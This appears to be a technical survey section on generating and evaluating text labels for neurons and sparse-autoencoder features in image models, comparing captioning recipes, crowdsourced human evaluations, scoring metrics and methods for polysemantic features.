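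Scores on generated images also hardly penalise a narrow label, as the pets example showed, so maximising them does not favour the broader of two labels. In the weightlifting example, the final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66 and lost to a higher-scoring label, although the researchers think it captures the neuron's broader meaning.

Describe-and-Dissect came last on AUC and second on correlation. Part of its low AUC comes from a bug that affected two of the six networks. The researchers also blame its cropping, which they think produces hard-to-interpret images and broad labels such as "various perched creatures".

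*LINE* also tests labels by using an image editor to delete the labelled object from a photograph while keeping the rest of the scene. For neurons labelled "volcano" and "steam train", this brought the activation close to zero. That is better evidence than top images can give, because everything that usually appears alongside the volcano is still there. The editor sometimes leaves the object in place or changes something else, so a person has to check the results.

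The method's results depend on the names it starts with and on its image generator. It never found the label "graduation attire" for one neuron, probably because none of the ImageNet names on the first scoreboard suggested it. The researchers expect the method to struggle with medical and satellite images, which image generators draw poorly.

### Testing the recipe one choice at a time

Most captioning papers change several parts of the method at once, so it is hard to tell which part helps. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) varied the parts separately in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. They labelled SAE features on computer-generated faces, tissue slides from head and neck cancers, and satellite photographs. GPT-4.1 wrote the labels, and they repeated the face experiments with Qwen3-VL, a smaller open model.

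Their SAEs have 512 or 768 features, and about 20 are active per image. The average feature is therefore active on 2.6% to 3.9% of images, more than ten times as often as in Dreyer and colleagues' dictionary. The results may not carry over to much rarer features.

The score comes from the detection test, with images instead of text and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The researchers tested each feature on up to 100 active and 100 inactive held-out images and reported the F1 score, where guessing gets 50%.

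This F1 differs from the one defined earlier. One label, "Old Wooden Interior Background", has a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.43. A harmonic mean can't be lower than both of its inputs, so the three numbers must be averages over two calculations, one that counts active images as the positives and one that counts inactive images. The label would get these scores if the judge found the wooden background in about a tenth of the active images and none of the inactive ones, but also if the judge found it in all the active images and about nine tenths of the inactive ones. The scores therefore show that the label is bad, but not whether it is too narrow or too broad.

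Repeated runs showed that differences of less than 0.6 points on faces, 0.9 on tissue and 0.5 on satellite images could be noise.

| Prompt | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 image | 48.2% | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| 4 images | 57.0% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| 24 images | 60.9% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Active and inactive images in two grids | 59.9% | 67.9% | 69.4% |
| Every image separate | 56.1% | 69.6% | 71.1% |

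More images helped on all three datasets, and most of the gain came from the first four. A single face gave labels no better than chance. That is understandable, because one portrait has hair, an expression, clothing, lighting and a background, and nothing in it shows the explainer which of them matters.

Grids of images worked better for faces, and separate images worked better for tissue and satellite photographs. Meissen and colleagues think this is because the faces are aligned, so an explainer can compare the same spot across a grid. Patches of tissue or land don't line up this way.

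### The strongest images can be the wrong ones

Meissen and colleagues then varied how strongly the example images had to activate the feature. They either sampled images at random from the upper part of the feature's active range or took only those that activated it most strongly.

| Images drawn from | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% of active images | 59.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
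| Top 50% | 62.0% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| Top 20% | 65.0% | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| Top 10% | 64.9% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Only the most extreme | 64.1% | 63.6% | 65.0% |

On faces, stronger images gave better labels almost to the end of the range. On the other two datasets, the strongest images gave the worst labels, by several points. On tissue, a full set of them did no better than the single image in the previous table.

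Captioning the strongest images can go wrong partly because those images are often outliers. One tissue feature responds to hypochromasia (unusually pale staining) and may be most active on empty slides. Empty slides do have very little stain, but a captioner given only empty slides can't infer that the feature responds to pale tissue. The computer-generated faces have few such outliers, which is probably why captioning the strongest images worked there.

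A feature's strongest images can also be too alike. If a feature responds to many kinds of pale tissue but its strongest images all show the same kind, the label will describe only that kind. One earlier method selects the strong images that most resemble each other, presumably to give the explainer a clear theme. In this comparison it scored 64.2% on faces, 63.5% on tissue and 64.5% on satellite images, about the same as using the strongest images.

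The test counts any activation above zero as active, so labels score better if they also cover weaker activations. The EleutherAI researchers found that in language models, too, labels written from the strongest examples missed many weaker ones. This is a reason to doubt the usual practice of captioning the top five or top 20 images. Using more images may repeat the same mistake if they all come from the strongest activations.

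### Images that do not activate the feature

Even a varied set of active images can't separate things that always occur together. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* describes a neuron that responds to cartons but could get the label "cat" because cats like to sit in cartons. Another responds to spiderwebs but could get the label "spider". To correct the first label, the explainer needs an image of a cat without a carton that leaves the neuron inactive.

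Meissen and colleagues compared several sources of such negative examples. They used their best settings from the earlier experiments.

| Negative examples | Faces | Faces (Qwen3-VL) | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 52.9% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random images with low activation | 65.9% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Real lookalikes | 59.7% | 59.0% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2% | 64.7% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

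Random negatives helped on faces and satellite images and made no detectable difference on tissue. They helped the smaller Qwen3-VL most, by 14 points.

A counterfactual is a pair of generated pictures that ideally differ only in the feature. To make one, the researchers take an image's vector $z$ and move it along the feature's direction $v$ until the activation $a(z)$ reaches a chosen target $a^*$:

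$$z^* = z + \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,\big(a^* - a(z)\big)$$

They do this once with a high target and once with a low one, and an image generator trained for the purpose turns both vectors back into pictures. For a glasses feature, the result should be the same face with and without glasses.

For faces, counterfactuals gave the best labels when GPT-4.1 was the explainer, beating random negatives by 1.3 points. With Qwen3-VL, they were 2.2 points worse than random negatives. On tissue and satellite images, they were worse than using no negatives. Meissen and colleagues explain this by the type of feature. A generator can remove a hat or glasses, but it is unclear what a satellite photograph of open water should look like without the water. The method also takes a lot of compute, since training the generator for one dataset took about three and a half days on four high-end GPUs.

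The two methods made different mistakes on faces. The labels from random negatives and counterfactuals both scored above 75% for 116 features, only one did for 114, and neither did for 281. Taking the better label for each feature would raise the average to 72.1%, but that figure is somewhat too high because the same scores are used to choose the labels and to compute the average.

The poor result for real lookalikes is surprising because *Contrastive Semantic Projection* recommends them. For each strongly activating image, its method finds the most similar image with below-average activation, then gives the explainer one grid of the strongly activating images and one of the lookalikes. The paper reports that this makes the labels more specific and more faithful. Meissen and colleagues think their lookalikes failed because real images that differ in only one concept are rare.

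Their search method may also have contributed. They move the image's vector to a low activation and retrieve the nearest real image, but their published formula doesn't require that image to have a low activation, so some of their "negatives" may activate the feature and mislead the explainer. Also, when the example images come from the top of the active range, the search aims for the top of the inactive range, where an image is most likely to be a borderline case. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* rules out images with above-average activation, so the two results don't directly conflict. Comparing lookalikes under a strict activation limit with random negatives, on the same features, would settle the matter.

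*Contrastive Semantic Projection* also uses lookalikes to choose a label by CLIP retrieval. If $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the CLIP vectors of a strong image and its lookalike, both of length 1, it replaces $x^+$ with

$$x^+ - \gamma\,(x^+ \cdot x^-)\,x^-$$

This removes a share $\gamma$ of what the two images have in common, such as the cat. But it also removes any part of "carton" that points in the same direction as "cat", so $\gamma$ usually has to stay below 1.

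*From Activation to Intervention* provides separate evidence that negatives (low-activation images) help, using test pairs that look alike but differ strongly in activation. Adding negatives to the top images raised accuracy by 3.9 to 6.9 points on bird and car photographs, and by about 2 points on ImageNet. The gain was probably larger for birds and cars because the photographs within each category resemble each other, so the top images share many irrelevant details.

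In these tests, GPT-5.6 worked directly from the images. Summarizing the images in a label loses some of the evidence. On 200 bird features, labels written from the top images alone were right on 62.9% of pairs, compared with 63.4% when GPT-5.6 used the same images without a label. With low-activation images added, the figures were 67.3% and 69.4%, so the one-sentence label lost more when there was more evidence to summarize.

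Absolute scores on this benchmark vary with the features sampled. Top images with a heatmap scored 63.4%, 66.3% and 70.6% in three experiments on the same dataset and encoder, so scores are best compared within one experiment.

Three of the choices that Meissen and colleagues tested look safe for a new kind of image: showing many images, avoiding the very strongest, and adding random images with low activation. The best layout, the exact activation range and the use of counterfactuals varied by dataset. An auditor who can't rerun the comparison could draw images from the stronger half of the active range. Compared with the best range for each dataset, this scored 3.0 points lower on faces, 0.4 lower on tissue and the same on satellite images.

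### Labels for known attributes

Meissen and colleagues checked their score on 14 face attributes with known correct labels, such as "eyeglasses" and "beard". For each attribute, they trained a simple classifier on the image vectors and treated its direction as the feature. The true names scored 88.2%, less than 100% because the classifiers don't track the attributes perfectly. Labels that GPT-4.1 wrote with random negatives scored 85.2%, and labels from counterfactuals scored 87.5%.

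The averages are close, but some of the labels are inaccurate. For "dark hair", GPT-4.1 wrote "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)", and for "red lipstick" it wrote "Dark/Black Lipstick". An average gap of 3 points over 14 labels adds up to 42 points, which could come from two or three bad labels.

Other labels add conditions that the attribute doesn't have. "Mouth open" became "Wide open mouth (shouting/screaming expression)", and "headphones" became "Wearing a headset with microphone". The added details probably do appear in the example images, so the labels seem accurate. But they exclude people who are yawning or wearing plain headphones, and each extra condition can lower recall but can't raise it. This happened even though the prompt asked for a short label and the main concept. *From Activation to Intervention* instead uses a prompt that asks for as much visual detail as the evidence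 supports, which encourages even more conditions.

These attributes are also much easier to label than SAE features. The same procedure scored 65.9% on SAE features from the same faces, about 19 points lower. Some of those features may have no short description, and others may have one that GPT-4.1 missed.

Meissen and colleagues also show that a wrong label can score well. Suppose a feature tracks a concept with precision and recall both equal to $\phi$. Suppose also that the label names a different concept, and that each concept is present in a share $c$ of the images that contain the other. If the feature's errors are independent of that overlap, then

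$$\text{precision} \approx c\,\phi \qquad \text{recall} \approx c\,\phi \qquad \text{F1} \approx c\,\phi$$

Suppose a feature tracks branches with $\phi = 0.95$, in a dataset where 90% of images with branches contain birds and 90% of images with birds contain branches. The label "bird" then gets an F1 of about 0.86. A correct label gets the same score when its feature tracks the concept with $\phi = 0.86$. Drawing more test images from the same dataset wouldn't lower the score for "bird", because birds and branches would overlap just as much.

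## How often do the labels match?

The best answer would come from people comparing labels with a fair sample of images, because the wrong label "bird" can get an F1 of 0.86 in automatic scoring. The most careful study of this kind, *Beyond Top Activations*, covers neurons rather than SAE features. Oikarinen, Yan, Kulkarni and Weng paid crowd workers to judge labels from five methods for 200 neurons. The best method averaged only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

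### A thousand labels on a small budget

The researchers drew 100 neurons at random from late layers of each of two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They first compared seven labelling methods with the SigLIP simulation test and kept the five best: CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA and Linear Explanations. Linear Explanations, by Oikarinen and Weng, describes a neuron with a weighted list of concepts, but the researchers limited it to a single concept.

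Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a label with 15 images and selected every image that contained what the label names. The score is the Pearson correlation between these judgements and the neuron's activations over the $n$ = 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar a_i\, \bar c_i$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$, and $\bar c_i$ is the judgement of whether the label applies. Both are standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

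Each judgement costs 0.4 cents. Having three raters judge each of 50,000 images would cost \$600 per label, or \$600,000 for the study's 1,000 labels. The researchers spent \$2,160 by showing raters only 180 images per label and correcting statistically for the raters' mistakes.

### Choosing the images

A random sample of 180 images is nearly useless for a rare concept. If one image in 1,000 shows it, the sample contains no example 84% of the time, and the correlation is then undefined.

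The researchers used importance sampling instead, which draws informative images more often and then gives them less weight. The estimate varies least if the chance of drawing an image is proportional to $|\bar a_i \bar c_i|$, the size of its contribution to the sum. For a rare concept, the largest contributions come from images that show the concept, whether or not they activate the neuron. Nobody knows $\bar c_i$ before the raters have worked, so SigLIP supplies a rough guess:

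$$q(x_i) = 0.8\, q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i) + 0.2\, p(x_i)$$

where $p$ is the uniform distribution and $q_{\text{SigLIP}}$ is proportional to $|\bar a_i \bar c_i|$ with SigLIP's guess in place of the true value. Each sampled image then counts with weight $p/q$. An image that is ten times as likely to appear as under random sampling counts one tenth as much, so on average the estimate stays correct even where SigLIP is wrong. The uniform part also keeps every weight at or below 5, which stops one unexpected image from dominating the result. With this method, about a thirteenth of the images gave the same accuracy.

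That saving depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* reports a simulation with 180 images per neuron, in which importance sampling reduced the average relative error of the estimated correlation from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognises almost perfectly. For concepts that SigLIP recognises only at close to chance, the error was 27% with or without importance sampling. Many of the textures and backgrounds that an auditor cares about could be in this second group.

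### Correcting for careless raters

The researchers measured how often raters are wrong by testing them on ten neurons whose concepts were ImageNet classes, so the correct answers were known. The raters were wrong on about 23% of images, which is not surprising given that they spent about 15 seconds on 15 pictures.

With an error rate of 23%, most images marked as showing a rare concept would not show it. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept. A single rater per image would correctly mark about 39 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. A majority vote among three raters would still wrongly mark about 6,700.

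The researchers therefore replaced the vote with a probability from Bayes' rule. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability that the concept is present, $\eta$ the error rate, and $s$ the number of raters out of $m$ who said yes. Then

$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^s\,\eta^{m-s}}{\pi(1-\eta)^s\,\eta^{m-s} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^s(1-\eta)^{m-s}}$$

With $\eta = 0.23$ and a prior of 0.05 for every image, three yes votes out of three give a probability of 0.66, and two out of three give only 0.15. A majority vote would count both as a definite yes.

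A second version takes the prior for each image from SigLIP. This gave the most accurate estimates in the researchers' tests, but the prior can outweigh people's votes. If the prior is 0.9, two yes votes out of three raise the probability to 0.97. If the prior is 0.001, three yes votes out of three raise it to only 0.04.

The Bayesian step reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three, and by about forty when combined with importance sampling. The researchers estimate that reaching the same accuracy with random images and majority votes would have cost about \$90,000. With 180 images and three raters, they expected an individual correlation to be off by about 20% of its value with the SigLIP prior and 25% with the uniform prior.

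At the study's budget of 540 human judgements per label, SigLIP contributes more than the crowd does. In the validation test, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human judgements per label. But the test used unambiguous ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognises well, so it probably makes SigLIP look better than it is.

The first version of this study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), reported different figures. It used 90 images and two raters per label, put the error rate at 13% after a test on five neurons, and gave the cost as \$720 against an estimated \$108,000. The increase to 23% in the later version suggests that the error rate is uncertain. The rate is probably higher still for labels vaguer than the names of ImageNet classes.

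Raters also agreed little with one another. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.19 for the vision transformer's. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they rated a sample from the validation test. Some of the disagreement arose because MAIA sometimes gave the label "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything a rater could look for in an image.

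### What the crowd found

The table gives the mean correlation for each method. The "raters only" column averages the published figures for the two models. It uses the uniform prior, so SigLIP affects it only through the choice of images.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Average | Average, raters only | Time to label the ResNet-50 layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.213 | 0.114 | 1 hour |
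| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.146 | 0.098 | 5 minutes |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.081 | 1 hour |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.072 | 255 hours |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 55 hours |

Linear Explanations came first under every method the researchers used to combine the ratings, but the size of its lead depends heavily on SigLIP. On the vision transformer, it scored 0.245 with the SigLIP prior and 0.102 with the uniform prior, from the same ratings. With the uniform prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either model ($p$ = 0.06 and 0.43). The larger lead may be inflated because this version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP's outputs to choose its concept. If SigLIP wrongly detects a concept in some images, that error can influence the choice of label and then raise the label's score. The researchers got nearly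 the same results with SigLIP 2 as the prior, but SigLIP 2 is closely related to SigLIP and may make the same errors.

The order of the other methods is less certain. In the first version of the study, CLIP-Dissect was also second on average, while MAIA, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect were within 0.005 of one another. In *LINE*'s comparison, which used different layers and networks, Describe-and-Dissect scored higher than CLIP-Dissect on correlation.

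A correlation of 0.21 means that a typical label accounts for about 4% of the variation in its neuron's activation (0.21 squared), not that 21% of the labels are right. For a rare feature that is simply on or off, and a label that applies to as many images as activate the feature, precision and recall would both be about 0.21. But the neurons in the study respond more strongly to some matching images than to others. A one-concept label can't predict these differences, so even a perfect one would score below 1.

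The low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves. One neuron in the ResNet-50 is active on both trains and invertebrates, which no single concept covers. The researchers found no very high correlations in that model. In the vision transformer, several labels scored above 0.5, including one for a neuron that seems to be active only on mountain goats. Letting Linear Explanations use several concepts per label raised its score in the automatic SigLIP test from 0.24 to 0.38 on the ResNet-50 and from 0.30 to 0.35 on the vision transformer.

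### Why language models did not win

MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use language models and can write any phrase, while CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations must choose from a list. The researchers were surprised that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did worse, and they offer two explanations. The first is that both methods work mainly from the images that activate the neuron most, so their labels tend to be too specific and to miss weaker activations. The second is that the quality of their labels varies more. MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was the best label for one neuron, but its labels for others missed the concept or added too much detail.

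Linear Explanations fits the whole range of activations, and the researchers think this is why it did best. That can't be the only reason, because CLIP-Dissect relies on the 100 most strongly activating images and still came second.

To save money, the researchers ran the two losing methods with weak models, using Llama 3.1 8B for Describe-and-Dissect and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o for MAIA. Both are far weaker than the explainers in recent work, such as GPT-5.6. On the first attempt, MAIA produced no label for about 10 of the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the vision transformer's. The study is therefore good evidence about these two methods as they stood, but only weak evidence about language models as explainers in general.

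Using non-expert raters may also have put them at a disadvantage. The researchers warn that such raters may favour simple labels over ones that need specialised knowledge.

The researchers expect methods based on language models to do better on SAE features. These features more often have a single meaning, so their strongest images should be a better guide to the rest. This is reasonable, but their study did not test it, and there is reason to doubt it. In Meissen and colleagues' experiments with SAE features on tissue and satellite images, the strongest images gave the worst labels.

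In a further test, similar to what an auditor does, the researchers took each class in three other image collections and searched the ResNet-50 labels for the one closest in meaning to the class name. They then measured how well that neuron separated images of the class from the rest. Linear Explanations found the best neurons on average, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.79, while Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.69 to 0.72. This gap is small compared with the gap in correlation, and on scene photographs Linear Explanations scored 0.727 and CLIP-Dissect 0.726. A search can therefore still find a somewhat useful neuron when the label is poor, though this test doesn't show how many relevant neurons the search missed.

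### The evidence on SAE features

Published human checks of labels for vision SAE features are few and small. The closest figure to a match rate comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose human judges accepted 75% of labels as a match for the active regions, but this measures only recall. Chiaburu and colleagues surveyed 16 participants about two features. Rao and colleagues compared feature names with people's annotations and got an IoU of 0.18, but they had first dropped the features with weak matches.

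Other studies that use people or annotations, such as that of Klotz and colleagues, test the features and not their labels. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), who ran large experiments comparing neurons with dictionary features, say that direct human evaluations of this kind are still limited. When researchers do check labels, they often use a model. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a language model judged the labels of 100 features for each encoder studied.

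Chiaburu and colleagues report the share of features for which simulated and real activations correlate significantly ($p$ < 0.05). It ranges from 36% to 81% across their 27 combinations and averages 71% for the MP SAEs, the sparsest type. This is not the share of correct labels, because a label can pass with a correlation that is significant but weak. In one combination, 43% of the features passed although their mean correlation was 0.02, probably because the test also counts negative correlations, where the label predicts the opposite of what the feature does.

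Annotations can at least show how many features a simple category name could fit. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained an SAE on the class token of every layer of DINOv2, 40 layers in all. For each feature, they took the set $C$ of ImageNet classes that activate it and found $h$, the narrowest WordNet category that contains them all. The feature's coverage is

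$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

where $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes in that category. A feature that is active on every kind of whale in ImageNet, and on nothing else, has a coverage of 1.

Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 (about one in a thousand) had a coverage above 0.99. Six of 491,520 random directions also exceeded 0.99, but none of the encoder's 61,440 neurons did. Layer 36 had 90 features that covered several classes perfectly, including features for sharks and rays, woodwind instruments and warships.

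The one-in-a-thousand figure understates how many features have a clear meaning. The total includes many early-layer features that are hardly ever active. If a whale feature is also active on submarines, its coverage falls almost to zero, because the narrowest category that contains both is enormous. ImageNet classes can't capture a feature for blur or red backgrounds at all. A feature that is active on only one class, however, automatically gets a coverage of 1, so Olson and colleagues also look at how high the category is in WordNet.

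### Five studies side by side

The table compares the crowdsourced study with four studies that score labels for vision SAE features automatically. The results cover labels written from images or chosen with a vision-language model, not labels from interventions.

| Study | What it scored | Measure | Chance | Result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Top Activations* | 200 neurons in two ImageNet models | Correlation with people's judgements, over a whole dataset | 0 | 0.10 to 0.21, by method | Earlier layers; labels with several concepts |
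| Chiaburu and colleagues | SAE features, three encoders | Correlation of simulated and real activations, per image cell | 0 (−0.01 with shuffled captions) | 0.02 to 0.43, by SAE, encoder and images | All but the 200 most active features per SAE; features with undefined scores |
| Meissen and colleagues | SAE features on faces, tissue and satellite images | F1, averaged over active and inactive images, with GPT-4.1 as judge | 50% | 67% to 71% with the best recipe for each dataset | The features' real rarity, since about half of the test images are active |
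| Ferrando and colleagues | SAE features of Gemma 3's image encoder | AUC on generated images; IoU with outlined regions | 0.5 for AUC; near 0 for IoU | AUC 0.72 and 0.79; IoU 0.21 and 0.20 | Weakly activating images, for IoU |
| *From Activation to Intervention* | SAE features on bird photographs | Share of image pairs where GPT-5.6 picks the one with the higher activation | 50% | 63% and 67% | Features more active on backgrounds; features without five suitable image pairs |

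These rows can't be meaningfully averaged, even if each is rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the same label for the same feature can score very differently on each metric. In the earlier example, a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 images. A label that covers those 100 images and 100 others has a correlation of 0.70 with the feature. Its AUC on generated images is 0.75, which rescales to 0.50. Its F1 on a test set with equal numbers of active and inactive images is 0.995, which rescales to 0.99.

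The samples also differ, mostly in ways that hide errors. Chiaburu and colleagues leave out rare features and *From Activation to Intervention* leaves out background features, so neither paper's scores measure how well labels fit the features it excludes. Only the crowdsourced study drew its units at random from a layer, and those units were neurons, which should be harder to label than SAE features.

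Scores also depend on the procedure that produces them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of SAEs in language models, reports that pipeline choices dominate the variance in such scores. In the crowdsourced study, for example, changing the prior halved the average for Linear Explanations without any new ratings.

A mean score is not enough to tell how many labels are wrong. An average correlation of 0.21 could come from a few excellent labels among many useless ones, or from labels that are all mediocre. Calculating an error rate requires a cut-off between right and wrong labels, and there is no agreed one. The crowdsourced study, for example, colours labels by quality in its figures. Its first version marked correlations below 0.15 in red, but the final version lowered that threshold to 0.10, so a label with a correlation of 0.12 went from red to yellow.

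An auditor who needs an error rate can measure it on the dictionary being audited. At the crowdsourced study's prices, judging the labels of 100 features would cost about \$216. Judging the same features with shuffled labels would cost the same again and give a baseline score for wrong labels. The sample has to be random and include rare features and features that respond to backgrounds, or the result will have the same gaps as the published figures.

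## What if a feature responds to several things?

Some labels score badly because no single concept covers everything that activates the feature. Suppose a feature is active on 100 probe images, 60 of dogs and 40 of wheels. The probe dataset has 80 dog images and 50 wheel images, and no image shows both.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| wheel | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
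| dog or wheel | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

"Dog" is the best single concept, but it misses 40 of the 100 active images. Its F1 of 0.67 matches that of a label in an earlier example that was twice too broad, so you can't detect a second meaning from the score alone. If the ten strongest images all show dogs, a captioner given those images would write "dog", and a person checking them would agree. An auditor who searched the labels for "wheel" would not find this feature.

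### Labels with several parts

A label can be a logical formula instead of a single concept. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends Network Dissection to produce such labels. The search starts with the single concepts that best overlap with the regions where a neuron is most active. It combines these with other concepts using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats. On the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

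Network Dissection had labelled one of these neurons "bullring". The ten-concept formula lists pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, and excludes football fields and railings. Its IoU is 0.17, compared with 0.05 for "bullring". The formula is more accurate, but the reader has to work out that it mostly describes sports fields.

A formula with several ORs doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic. The neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, which the dataset doesn't annotate. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the other 88, 28 responded to one visual theme, though the words in their formulas had little to do with each other.

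The search for these formulas keeps only ten candidates at each step, so it can miss the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) looks for formulas with the provably highest IoU. But a higher IoU doesn't always mean a better label, because longer formulas can raise the score artificially.

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) make the same criticism and add that earlier methods explain only the strongest 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa et al. instead divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a three-concept formula for each range. This gave a mean IoU of 0.15, compared with 0.08 for one formula and 0.05 for one concept, but most of the gain comes from the weakest activations.

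| Activation range | Mean IoU | Share of neurons with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

A default label is a formula such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", which covers part of almost any picture. The method gives untrained networks the same kind of label, so the high IoU in the weakest range is little evidence of what the neuron has learned. In the strongest range, the score is hardly better than that of a single formula.

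Looking at all five activation ranges reveals more meanings. For example, one neuron responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range, though they call this inspection subjective. A label covering all five ranges has five formulas and fifteen concepts, which Oikarinen and Weng consider hard to understand.

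Their alternative, Linear Explanations, is a weighted sum. The predicted activation on image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is in the image and $w_i$ is its weight. The method fits the weights to the neuron's activations on all the training images, not only the strongest. It adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would help too little.

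Oikarinen and Weng justify using all the images with an experiment on a ResNet-50. They set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly, out of 50,000, accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth accounted for 31%. CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. These figures shouldn't carry over directly to SAE features. Setting a feature to zero on an image where it is already zero changes nothing, so all of a sparse feature's effect comes from the few images that activate it.

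One neuron in that network responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. The older methods described only the snow. A weighted sum of concepts can include both, with smaller weights for the animals. Labels with several concepts did better in the automatic test, but the method ranked first in the human ratings with its one-concept version. Nobody has shown that the longer labels work as well for people as they do for SigLIP.

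A weighted sum is also harder to read than a list, since the reader has to judge whether a weight of 2.6 for "ski" is large. It can't express some meanings. For the neuron that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone, any positive weight on "grass" predicts some activation for an empty lawn. A formula with AND can express this condition.

The most readable option is a plain list of meanings. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, make one as follows:

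1. They drop neurons whose strongest activations don't stand out clearly from their typical ones.
2. For each remaining neuron, they crop the 20 strongest images to the active region and group the crops by similarity.
3. CLIP picks two concepts from a word list for each group.
4. An image generator draws each concept, and they record how often the drawings activate the neuron above its top-1% threshold.
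5. They discard concepts whose rate is below the average.

For one neuron, the concepts "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" both came from the images that activated it most strongly. Drawings of the beards activated it 26% of the time and drawings of the coats 98% of the time, so only "curly dense coat" was a good label.

On a ResNet-50, the final concepts had a mean activation rate of 86%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Much of this lead comes from discarding weak concepts and difficult neurons. Without the check in steps 4 and 5, the rate was 73%. Without the grouping, it was 82%, so separating the meanings added only a few points.

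The activation rate, like other scores based on generated images, can't show whether the list is complete. The method also can't find a meaning that is absent from the 20 images that activate the feature most strongly. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also groups strong activations to write several descriptions per feature, but for language models. It adds a separate score for how diverse the descriptions are.

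Grouping by appearance can fail if two meanings look alike or if images with the same meaning look very different. *DUNE* (2026) instead groups activations by what caused them. For each image region that activates a unit, it computes how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. If a unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans, different earlier units should be responsible in each case, which gives three groups. This method doesn't require choosing the number of groups in advance.

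A longer label can faithfully describe a feature that responds to several things, but it doesn't make the feature any simpler. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a feature with five unrelated meanings can score as well as a feature with one, provided the label lists all five. High label scores are therefore not evidence that an SAE has separated the concepts. An auditor who switches off the dog-and-wheel feature to remove a wheel shortcut will also change how the model handles dogs, however good the label is.

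### Do SAEs remove the problem?

SAEs are meant to give each concept its own feature, and they seem to reduce polysemanticity. The main evidence for image models comes from the MonoSemanticity score, which Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The score is high if the images that activate a feature are similar to one another according to a separate image encoder.

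Their published formula divides by the number of all image pairs, like the version that Chiaburu and colleagues used. Under that formula, a score of 1.00 would require a feature that is fully active on every image, and images that are all alike. Yet Pach and colleagues report scores of 1.00 for the best features of their widest SAEs, which keep only about 20 features active per image. Their results fit an average weighted by activation, which is also how they describe the score in words:

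$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{l \neq i} a_i\, a_l\, S_{il}}{\sum_{i}\sum_{l \neq i} a_i\, a_l}$$

As before, $a_i$ is the feature's rescaled activation on image $i$, and $S_{il}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $l$.

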